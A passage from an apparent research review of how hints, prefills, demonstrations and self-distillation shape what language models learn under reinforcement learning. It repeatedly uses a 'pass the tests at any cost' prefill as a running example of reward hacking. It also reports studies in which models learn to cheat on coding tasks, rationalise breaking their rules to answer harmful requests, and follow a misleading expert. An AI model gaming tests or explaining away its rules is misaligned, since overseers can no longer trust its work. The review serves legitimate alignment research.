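| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
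| Hard and 256 easy, with guidance | 14.3% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

On the hard problems alone, guidance added only two points, although it helped more when the model had 16 attempts (from 32.9% to 42.5%). It made the biggest difference in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, where success on the hard ones had fallen to 2.2%. Some of that drop may be because a model trained for a fixed number of steps sees each hard problem less often in a larger mixture.

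Ray interference complicates the third view. Both rows in each pair in the table use the same reward rule and give the same reward for a correct answer to a hard problem. The trained models differ because the aid changed which successes were available to reward.

### Why guidance carries over

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer with what they call stitching. The model can often finish a solution once it reaches certain points. Guidance puts the model at such a point, and training teaches it to finish reliably from there. After that, an unguided attempt only has to reach a point from which the model already knows how to continue, rather than solve the whole problem by luck. When it reaches one, the reward strengthens the steps that led there.

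For this to work, unguided attempts have to reach those points, even though the model would almost never write the guidance itself. The researchers think long reasoning makes this possible. A reasoning model checks its work, backs up and starts over, so a guided attempt often returns to ideas near the beginning of the problem, which an unguided attempt might also reach.

They tested this by changing the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of the partial solution, which should keep guided attempts away from the early steps. The model then did better on the guided problems and worse on the unguided ones than with the original instruction.

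This result is a problem for the strict form of the third view, because the reward alone doesn't determine whether the outcome is an unaided skill or a conditional one. Both runs used the same hard problems, guidance and reward, but different instructions for using the guidance changed how much of the skill survived without it. In the toy model, the run where less of the skill survived is the one where more of the learning went into b, the part that works only with the aid.

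The aid didn't entirely drop out, either. Qu and colleagues compared unguided answers to an inequality problem. The guidance for that problem had found the answer by building an extreme case. The model trained with the original instruction also looked for extreme cases, though not the one in the guidance, while the model trained with the changed instruction took a different, shallower approach. This is a single example, but it suggests that some of the aid's ideas stayed where transfer worked best. Together with the decline of the Erdős–Gallai theorem, it fits a milder version of the third view, in which ideas from the aid stay if they help earn reward and fade if something else works better.

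Setlur and colleagues doubt that stitching is the full explanation. Better finishing would help even if the model began its unaided attempts exactly as before. But they found that the early parts of unaided answers changed too, with the methods used there rising and falling together with those in the prefixed answers. They think that many different texts lead the model to similar internal states, so that a reward earned in one context also shifts what it writes in another. Qu and colleagues likewise treat internal states as what matters, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. (Amrith Setlur co-led both projects.)

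### Many best policies

The shaping and consistency theorems describe the best policies, which training doesn't reach. The POPE model with the highest score in the table still fails about 84% of its first attempts at problems it trained on. The behavior of such a model depends on the path training takes, which the aid can change. Wiewiora showed that even the potentials in the shaping theorem act as a different starting point. That difference disappears only if learning continues long enough.

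Even perfect training would not settle the question, because many policies can share the highest score. A model whose goal is to pass the tests and one whose goal is to complete the task can both write honest code for every training problem, and no theorem about rewards can establish which one training will produce. The two models would behave differently only on a problem outside the training set, such as one with a faulty test.

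The proof of the consistency theorem relies on a policy that writes every stored solution word for word, including the part that served as the prefix. Suppose each stored solution begins with "The tests are what count, so I will start with them." Then one of the best policies starts every unaided answer with that sentence, the most literal form of internalization, while another never writes it. The theorem guarantees that both solve the problems, but it doesn't determine which one training will produce.

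### From mathematical strategy to motive

Back-generalization is about how a model solves problems, and reward affects a method of proof differently from a fixation on tests. Using the Erdős–Gallai theorem apparently led to fewer correct answers than the alternatives, so the reward discouraged it. The reward would not discourage a habit of thought that doesn't affect the answer.

A fixation on tests may also increase reward. If the tests are correct, a model that pays close attention to them will probably write working code more often, and the fixation then grows, as in the toy model. In that case the third view, like internalization, predicts that the fixation will persist. The two views disagree only about habits that the aid brings out but that don't affect the reward.

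Masking the prefill may not stop the model from learning the attitude it expresses. If the prefill is "The tests are what count, so I will start with them," the update skips that sentence but still trains on the reasoning that follows, which will probably keep focusing on the tests. Setlur and colleagues found that methods used after a prefix also appear in answers without one. If attitudes transfer the same way, this back-generalization could carry over the fixation on tests along with the skill.

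Neither group measured anything like an attitude, but their set-up could be used to do so. A developer could train two models with the same prefill about tests, masking the updates as in PrefixRL. One model would get problems where attention to the tests makes honest solutions more likely, and the other would get problems where it makes no difference. The developer would then give both models faulty tests without the prefill. If the reward shapes the behavior, only the first model should have become more fixated on tests, whereas both should have if a model learns whatever the aid elicits.

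## Whether the strength and withdrawal of a hint decide what transfers

Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat the guidance it was given, and this instruction alone changed how much of a skill it retained without guidance. What transfers therefore depends partly on the aid, even when the reward stays the same. Developers can control how much of the solution a hint reveals and whether the model ever has to work without it. If these two features decide what transfers, the three views may each be right about different training runs.

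### Hints that appear only after failure

The self-hinting method of Liao and colleagues gives the model a plan, at one of three levels of detail, only after a whole group of unaided attempts at a problem has failed. Hints for a problem therefore stop once the model can solve it alone, rather than on a fixed schedule. Llama-3.2-3B used fewer and fewer hints as training went on.

Liao and colleagues tested variants of the method on 4,500 problems so hard that ordinary training had never produced a correct answer to them. Afterwards they measured Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, without hints:

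- 59.2% when hints appeared only after failure
- 58.3% when the model always had a second-level hint
- 56.5% when the model wrote its answers with hints but the weight update left the hints out

The model that always had a hint in training did nearly as well when tested without one as the model whose hints were withdrawn. This fits poorly with a strict conditional view and suggests that withdrawal matters less than one might expect, at least when the hint is only a plan. Training on the same problems without hints made the model worse over time.

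Leaving the hint out of the update trains the unaided model directly, but it gave the lowest score of the three. The toy model predicted no such disadvantage, but it only had to learn a single choice, while a real model has to learn long answers that it would hardly ever have written without the hint.

### Rewarding hints that transfer

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* introduces HiLL, which trains a second model to write hints for the first. When every attempt in a group fails, the second model receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. The first model then tries the problem eight times with each hint.

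HiLL scores a hint partly by how much the successes depend on it. For a correct answer y to problem x with hint h, the hint reliance is

ρ(y) = log π(y|x, h) − log π(y|x)

This is the logarithm of the importance weight with its sign reversed. A reliance of 0 means that the answer was just as likely without the hint. Averaged over all correct hinted answers, reliance splits into two parts:

ρ̄ = log(p_h / p) + D

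Here p_h and p are the success rates with and without the hint, and D measures how much the correct hinted answers differ from the correct unhinted ones. D is never negative, so p is at least p_h · e^(−ρ̄).

In the running example, the line "pass the tests at any cost" raised the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4. The first part is then log 2,500, or about 7.8, for any hint that helps this much. If two hints help equally, successes from the one with lower reliance look more like the model's own. However, the bound describes the model before the update and doesn't predict how much training on the hinted answers will improve unhinted ones.

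The hint writer's reward multiplies two factors:

R = [1 − (1 − p_h)^G − p_h^G] · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0) / T)

A hint's score has two factors. The first is the chance that a group of G attempts has mixed results, which GRPO needs. The second shrinks as reliance on the hint grows, and it depends on ρ̂, the reliance per token, and a constant T that the researchers set to 0.3. Hints that leak the answer or break the required format get a score of −0.2 instead. The model trains on the attempts made with the best-scoring hint, and that hint stays in the prompt during the update.

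With the second factor, the hint writer produced shorter and more general hints. For one geometry problem, its 18-word hint suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the model succeeded 13% of the time. Without the second factor, it wrote a 108-word hint that set up the equations, and the model succeeded 38% of the time. The table shows average accuracy without hints on the six mathematics tests, after training on the same 15,000 problems.

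| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints written by GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-hinting after failure | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL, first factor only | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL, both factors | 24.6% | 44.2% |

HiLL used Qwen3-4B only as the starting point for its hint writer. When Liao and colleagues trained that model to solve the problems, it reached 70.0% with self-hinting and 68.7% with plain GRPO. The second factor in HiLL added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen2.5. The gains are small, and each figure is from the method's checkpoint that scored best on those same tests, so some of the differences may be luck.

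One of HiLL's examples shows a weakness in its reliance score. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint mentions "a result just above 25". The filter for leaked answers missed this, and the reliance score would barely change either, because a leaked number affects only a few tokens of a long solution.

A hint can also score well for transfer while bringing out a disposition that the developer doesn't want. Suppose, as in the toy model, that the fixation on tests appears in half of the hinted successes and 1.8% of the unhinted ones. If nothing else differs, this adds about 1.3 to the total reliance, which lowers the second factor only from 0.95 to 0.94 in an answer of 500 tokens.

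### When hinted attempts crowd out unhinted ones

The hints from GPT-5.2 did no better than no hints. Liao and colleagues suspect that the hints reveal too much, but the method that used them also put hinted and unhinted attempts in the same group, which can itself hurt performance.

*ADHint* explains how pooling hinted and unhinted attempts can favor the hinted ones. Its hints are the openings of solutions by a stronger model. Suppose a developer pools eight hinted attempts, of which six succeed, with eight unhinted attempts, of which one succeeds. The average reward is 7/16, so each success gets an advantage of +0.56 and each failure −0.44. The advantages add up to +2.5 for the hinted attempts and −2.5 for the unhinted ones, so the update favors the hinted attempts. If the update also trains on the words of the hint, as in *ADHint*, and the hint is long, much of the favored text comes from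 the stronger model. In a run with pooled groups, the reward for hinted attempts kept rising while the reward for unhinted ones collapsed.

*ADHint* scales the advantages by difficulty, so in this example the one unhinted success gets +1.97 and each hinted success only +0.33. It also has the model try the problem without a hint first, then shows it more of the solution the more often it failed, up to a maximum.

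The choice of maximum gives the most direct evidence about hint strength. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, had these average scores on six reasoning benchmarks without hints:

| Maximum share of the solution in the hint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% (plain GRPO) | 56.5% |
| 20% | 58.6% |
| 40% | 58.0% |
| 60% | 56.2% |

The benefit had disappeared by 60%. These scores come from one attempt per question. With eight randomly sampled attempts per question, even the 40% setting averaged slightly less than plain GRPO.

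Fading the hints on a fixed schedule gave 57.6%, which is better than no hints but worse than adjusting them to each problem. The model's word choice became much more random late in that run, as the hints grew shorter. *ADHint* interprets this as a sign that the model had memorized surface patterns from the hints.

The version with pooled groups still scored 57.7% without hints. This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in unhinted ability, unless the score comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

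### Fixed hints and recomputed hints

Adjusting hints during training doesn't always help. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender system to predict the next product in a customer's history. The system writes each product as a four-token code, ordered from broad to specific, so a wrong first token rules out the right product.

Before reinforcement learning, they looked for the shortest opening of the correct code that let the system find the product within 16 tries. They then kept that hint throughout training. By the end, 12% of groups had no learning signal on arts and crafts data, compared with about 55% without hints. On musical instruments, the share was 17%, compared with 63% without hints.

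Results without hints were mixed. For musical instruments, the right product appeared among the top 50 suggestions 19.9% of the time, up from 16.8% with plain GRPO, but among the top five 10.1% of the time, down from 10.3%. On most measures, fixed hints worked better than hints recomputed during training. Zhang and colleagues think recomputing the hints keeps changing what the system is learning to do.

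Liao and colleagues found the opposite with written plans. Fresh plans from the current model gave scores 2.0 points higher than plans written before training, even when each problem had ten of the older plans. But they changed the content of the hints, while Zhang and colleagues changed only how many tokens of the correct code the system saw. A four-token code is also too short for checking and starting over, which Qu and colleagues think helps reasoning skills transfer. The recommender result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models.

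### The agent that followed an expert

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent that came to depend on its aid. In a simulated world, the agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, but it wasn't told the order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses.

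The reward was correct throughout. But in training, following the expert earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order, so training didn't favor learning the order over following the expert.

Also in 2022, a team at DeepMind trained this kind of agent with an expert that disappeared part of the time. The agent learned to remember the route and continue without the expert. Remembering the route doesn't necessarily change what the agent is trying to do, because an agent that has learned to repeat whatever route it was shown would presumably repeat a wrong one too.

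### Knowledge the learner cannot have

The agent could at least see where the expert went. Other aids depend on privileged information, which is available only in training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) takes from robotics the rule that such information is safe if the learner can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. For example, researchers trained one driving agent on the exact layout of the scene, then trained a second agent to imitate it using only a camera. This worked because the camera image showed much the same layout.

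If the learner can't reconstruct the information, an imitation gap opens up between what the teacher does and what the student can learn from it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate it with a row of doors. With four doors, the example works like this:

1. The first door needs a code, which stays the same and which the student can discover by trial and error. Behind it is a reward of 1.
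2. The other three open freely. One has a reward of 2 and the other two have −2, and the good door changes each time.
3. The teacher knows which door is good, opens it immediately and always gets 2.
4. The student sees the teacher open each of the three doors equally often, with no visible reason. It learns to pick one at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −0.67.

Without the teacher, the student could at best learn the code and earn 1, but imitation has taught it to guess, which is worse. Later reinforcement learning may not fix this, because the student has stopped trying the first door and is unlikely to find a long code by chance.

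Weihs and colleagues proved that, in general, a perfect imitator learns the average of what the teacher does across all the situations that look the same to the student. *RAIL* (2026) shows that there is no gap if, given what the student sees, the teacher's extra information makes no difference to its action. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) adds that an informed expert never demonstrates the exploration that an uninformed learner needs, just as the teacher in the doors example never has to work out a code.

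Averaging can also leave the student with nothing to learn. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a student writes a string of random zeros and ones and succeeds if they are all the same. With ten digits, that happens once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. A student who followed this advice throughout would always succeed. But the last digit is random, so the advice at each position averages out to half zeros and half ones. The student already writes that mix, so the update is zero. Rewarding success would work better, since rewarding one string of ten ones makes ones more likely at every position.

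### Learning to sound sure

The imitation gap arises in language models during self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that is given the solution teaches a copy that isn't. This is context distillation with the solution as the context.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a solution affects a model's reasoning. They gave 100 fairly hard mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

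| What the model was given | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Also the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Also the full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the full solution, it wrote confident answers. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 800 of these answers and tested it without solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, compared with 51.0% after fine-tuning on 800 answers written without seeing a solution. All the answers in both sets were correct, so the larger drop came from how the answers reached their conclusions.

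The confident answers were also much shorter, so the lack of doubt might not have caused the drop in accuracy. To check, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with a penalty on the doubt words. Answers again became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that models fine-tuned on their own correct answers without expressions of doubt also got worse. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% to 6.7% (two questions) and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3% (four questions).

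This is strong evidence for internalization. With the aid, the model learned to sound confident and stop checking, and it still does this in use, without the information that had justified it.

The harm depends on how varied the problems are, because doubt is less useful on familiar problems than on new ones. Earlier work found that self-distillation made chemistry answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry data contained only six main types of problem, and that the same types appeared in training and testing.

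The outcome also depends on what the teacher sees, though the results don't fit a single scale of strength. *DOPD* (2026) compared five kinds of information for a teacher. Showing the teacher final answers left the student worse off than showing it nothing extra, while a list of steps without the calculations raised the student's scores by 8.3 and 10.4 points on two tests. Robert and Qader therefore rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher and a plan as much safer. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, a short write-up that included the answer did less harm than the full reasoning. The choice of teacher may explain this disagreement, since *DOPD* used a stronger model to teach a weaker one, as Robert and Qader note. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also finds that extra context can widen the difference between teacher and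 student without making the teaching more useful.

### Attitudes give nothing away

For skills, hint strength explains much of the disagreement between the conditional view and the other two. Skills learned with plans carried over even when the model always had the plans, while hints containing up to 60% of a solution brought no benefit, and skills learned with Setlur and colleagues' very long prefixes carried over only slowly. Withdrawing the hint helps a little, but keeping hinted successes from outweighing unhinted practice helps more.

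Withdrawing the hint is less useful for distinguishing internalization from the effect of reward. Once the hint is gone, the reward depends on unaided work, so habits that hurt unaided work, such as false confidence, should fade. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with the DeepSeek model, GRPO slightly increased the number of doubt words and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation from full solutions removed many of the doubt words and lowered accuracy by about 40% relative to its original value.

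If a fixation on tests doesn't lower the score, the model can carry it into its unaided attempts and still earn full reward, so fading the hint doesn't penalize it. None of the hint studies looked for behaviors like this, because they measured accuracy.

The imitation gap doesn't prevent the attitude from transferring either. The line "pass the tests at any cost" contains no information about the solution, and a model needs no hidden facts to prioritize passing tests. By the rule from robotics, this makes the attitude easy to learn without the line. Weak, general hints that help a skill transfer may therefore transfer the attitude they express just as well.

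## Whether demonstrations leave a mark that later reinforcement learning does not erase

A hint only influences the answer a model writes, whereas a demonstration supplies the whole answer, including its author's habits of reasoning. Developers usually follow demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which may remove the habits the model copied. Whether it does depends partly on how developers use the demonstrations in training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken answers that the model still produces.

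### Three ways to train on demonstrations

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to copy demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues compared this method with PrefixRL, their method of starting the model partway through a correct solution. With fine-tuning first, the model solved a larger share of problems on a single attempt, but pass@64, the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

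These two measures can move in opposite directions because pass@64 depends on variety. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time has a pass@64 of 99.9%. A model that always solves the same 20% of problems and never solves the rest does better on single attempts, but its pass@64 is 20%.

Fine-tuning sharply lowered the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy kept falling during reinforcement learning, to as little as 0.01, which is roughly the entropy of a model that gives one token a probability of 99.9% at every step. The demonstrations were the model's own rare successes, so a model can lose variety even when it isn't copying a foreign style. Setlur and colleagues expect that a much larger set of solutions would help but require more resources.

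Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, combine copying and reward in the same update. Their method, LUFFY, adds a solution by DeepSeek-R1 to the model's own seven rollouts. That solution's advantage is 0.875 when all seven rollouts fail and 0.125 when six succeed, so the model copies less as it improves.

Under an early version of LUFFY, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell even faster than under plain reinforcement learning. The update for each of R1's tokens was proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This factor is 0.25 for a token at 50% and about 0.01 for a token at 1%, so training mostly reinforced the parts of R1's solution that the model was already likely to write. Yan and colleagues replaced p in the objective with p/(p + 0.1), which changes the two factors to about 0.07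 and 0.08. Entropy then stayed higher than under plain reinforcement learning.

They compared several methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All the training was on mathematics, and the other tests covered science and general knowledge.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 44.1% | 47.5% |
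| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

A model fine-tuned on R1's demonstrations and then trained with reinforcement learning did well on mathematics but scored 12.5 points below reinforcement learning alone on the other tests, so the later training did not erase the effect of the demonstrations. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to rigid imitation of R1, which also made the model's answers excessively long. LUFFY avoided this loss, but it beat reinforcement learning alone by only half a point outside mathematics.

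Results on models that also read images were less favorable. *ADHint* reports that, with one attempt per question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 44.3% with LUFFY, 44.3% with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and 56.5% with plain GRPO. Over eight sampled attempts, however, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 58.5%, slightly above GRPO's 57.2%. The apparent damage from demonstrations can therefore depend on how the tester samples answers.

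A developer can also use importance weights to add demonstrations to reinforcement learning. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, the current model assigned such low probability to the stored solutions that some token weights were around 0.001. The demonstrations made the updates noisy, the gradient spiked, and the training reward collapsed.

### The debate over memorization

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested whether models could still do a task after its rules changed. In one task, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With the cards described in text, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, models trained on compass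 directions had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Their accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning.

The reinforcement learning in these comparisons started from a model that had already had some fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model gave long, rambling answers to the card problems, and every run failed. Too much fine-tuning was also a problem. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a heavily fine-tuned model, it kept using the old card rule even when the new one applied. Reward came only from games played by the old rule, so nothing in training discouraged this.

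Several researchers argue that the fine-tuning in such comparisons was weak. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that plain fine-tuning could match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined how the amount of training data affects the comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning sampled eight rollouts per problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on the other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning did less well. Fine-tuning nearly caught up when it used as many correct solutions as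 reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of rollouts, closed the remaining gap.

Fine-tuning on answers from the reinforcement-trained model generalized better than fine-tuning on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best large dataset took 90% of its answers from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and fine-tuning on it generalized better than reinforcement learning. This weakens the claim that models can only memorize demonstrations. But it doesn't show that demonstrations can replace exploration, because most of these demonstrations came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

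Some of the measured gap may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, while the original model scored 9.2%. Random guessing would score around 10%, so the fine-tuned model probably often failed to answer in a format that could be scored.

Whether to fine-tune before reinforcement learning also depends on the model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) says that doing so mainly helps weak models and can harm strong ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that when training problems were scarce, models needed prior fine-tuning on reasoning to learn much from rewards. The fine-tuning method matters as well. In *PriFT* (2026), a method called DFT initially produced a better model than standard fine-tuning,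 but that model gained less from later reinforcement learning, especially when it had 16 attempts.

### Why reinforcement learning changes so little

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, suggest why a copied habit might survive. They trained models on new tasks by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, then tested the models' older skills. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older skills nearly intact, while fine-tuning damaged them. The best predictor of the damage was how far the model's probabilities had moved on the new task, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models. This explained 96% of the variation in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

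In the image experiment, a network had to label a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose a network shown a 4 assigns 50% probability to "four", 10% to "eight" and 40% to the odd digits. Reinforcement learning can move the 40% to "four" and "eight", which the network already gives. If the demonstrations label the image "zero", fine-tuning has to move nearly all the probability to an answer the network hardly ever gave. Both methods make the network correct, but fine-tuning changes it much more.

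Fine-tuning can avoid this damage. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the least change to the model, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on answers from a reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning. This fits the results of Hou and colleagues and suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm.

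Reinforcement learning that follows demonstrations starts from a model that has already copied them. By the same reasoning, it should stay close to that model and keep any copied habit that doesn't reduce reward. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they used language models that had already been trained to follow instructions, and they included instruction following among the older skills they measured. This is weak evidence that what a model learns from fine-tuning can last.

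### Wrong answers with the right habits

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the habits in a demonstration from the effect of its answer. It used Countdown, the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues later used in their cheating experiments. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches (backtracking), while Llama rarely did either.

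They therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that showed chosen habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Examples with backtracking let Llama match Qwen's progress. Examples in which every final answer was wrong worked just as well if the reasoning showed the right habits. Examples filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30–35%, so the length of the examples didn't explain the improvement.

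So the useful part of these demonstrations was the way of reasoning, which a model can copy even when the answers are wrong. Azarbal's experiment with honest code suggested that a model can also copy a bad way of reasoning from correct answers.

Whether a copied habit survived reinforcement learning could depend on which other habits the model had learned with it. When the examples showed four habits (checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target), reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Setting subgoals and working backward each persisted when the examples paired them with backtracking alone.

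### How reward filters a copied style

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes a mechanism that could produce this pattern. It considers reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) relative to the incorrect ones, whatever style the answer is in. If a style starts with share q and succeeds with probability c, its share afterwards is proportional to

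q · [1 + c(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Suppose a model has copied some demonstrations and 30% of its answers now show the fixation on tests. If those answers succeed as often as the others, the share stays at 30%, however strong the penalty is. If they succeed half as often, the share falls, but never below about 18%. With no penalty, as in LUFFY, training can keep favoring the more successful style until the other disappears.

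A habit's share also depends on how useful the other habits are, because all the shares must add up to 1. A moderately useful habit's share grows when the others are useless, but shrinks when they are better. That may be why subgoal setting declined in Gandhi's experiment when checking and backtracking were also present. However, the formula ignores that several habits can appear in one answer.

Reinforcement learning is less able to remove a fixation when fine-tuning has collapsed the model's entropy. If 99.9% of rollouts show the fixation after fine-tuning, a group of 16 contains a rollout without it only about 1.6% of the time. Training then gets almost no reward signal against the fixation, even if it makes the answers worse.

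### Copied traits under later training

Studies from 2026 give mixed results on how long trained traits last. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude that expressed a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior. Later fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. The effect was more durable when the original training also included Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests. Adding them only afterwards restored the model's score on a science test but eroded the effect.

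That later training was more copying, not reinforcement learning. De la Fuente and Conmy also cite work on Google's Gemini suggesting that many of the model's safety-related properties come from pretraining and fine-tuning rather than later reinforcement learning. If so, those properties persisted through a full commercial training process.

Training on reward alone can remove a trait quickly, at least in a simulation. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned rules of conduct from people and then earned reward only for completing tasks. Their chance of breaking a rule rose from under 1% to 99.9%, passing 99% within five encounters with each situation. When training continued to replay the earlier lessons, one network kept following the rules almost perfectly. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the speed may not carry over.

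Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a similar test on a language model. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. This character training combined fine-tuning on documents and example answers with some reinforcement learning, so it involved more than demonstrations. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

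In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the character-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared. Adding a reward for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, and the rate of harmful answers at 120 steps was 65%. This protected less than replay did in the simulation, perhaps because the model could learn to follow the constitution on ordinary prompts and violate it on the mathematical ones.

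In the other experiment, the models trained on programming tasks that they could cheat on. The character-trained models learned to cheat there too, but they still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses words like "grateful". So the character training still had some effect on tasks unlike those where cheating had earned reward.

A trait can also fade when training doesn't penalize it. The constitution included a preference for American companies, which often weakened even though neither experiment rewarded the model for dropping it. The prediction drawn from *RL's Razor*, that habits should stay if they don't reduce reward, is therefore only roughly right.

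Traits that come from reinforcement learning may be harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its score on a test of misaligned behavior fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the earlier reinforcement learning. The paper did not include a matching run that taught the same traits through demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that traits last longer when learned from reward than from demonstrations.

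Later training can also strengthen a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona or belief and repeatedly trained them on their own answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually faded or stayed the same, but it could grow when they kept training the same model to prefer its own answers over alternatives. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, reward made cheating grow much faster, from rare in the demonstrations to common after reinforcement learning.

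In Khursheed's harmful-request experiment, the character-trained models still consulted their rules after reinforcement learning had changed their behavior, but now did so to justify breaking them. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original gpt-oss-20b did this in 34% of its harmful answers after the same reinforcement learning, and often treated the request as an ordinary mathematics problem.

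## Whether steering and guided decoding act like prompts

Hints, prefills and demonstrations reach the model as text. A steering vector instead changes the model's activations, and guided decoding changes how the sampler chooses each token. If a developer uses steering or guided decoding in place of a prompt like "pass the tests at any cost", the context contains no such instruction, so the simplest version of the conditional view, in which the model learns to do something when asked, doesn't apply.

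This may change what the model learns, depending largely on whether the developer switches the aid off before the weight update. If the aid is off, the update uses only the text that the aid helped produce. If it stays on, the update starts from activations or probabilities that the aid has changed, and a steering vector and a prompt can then have quite different effects.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

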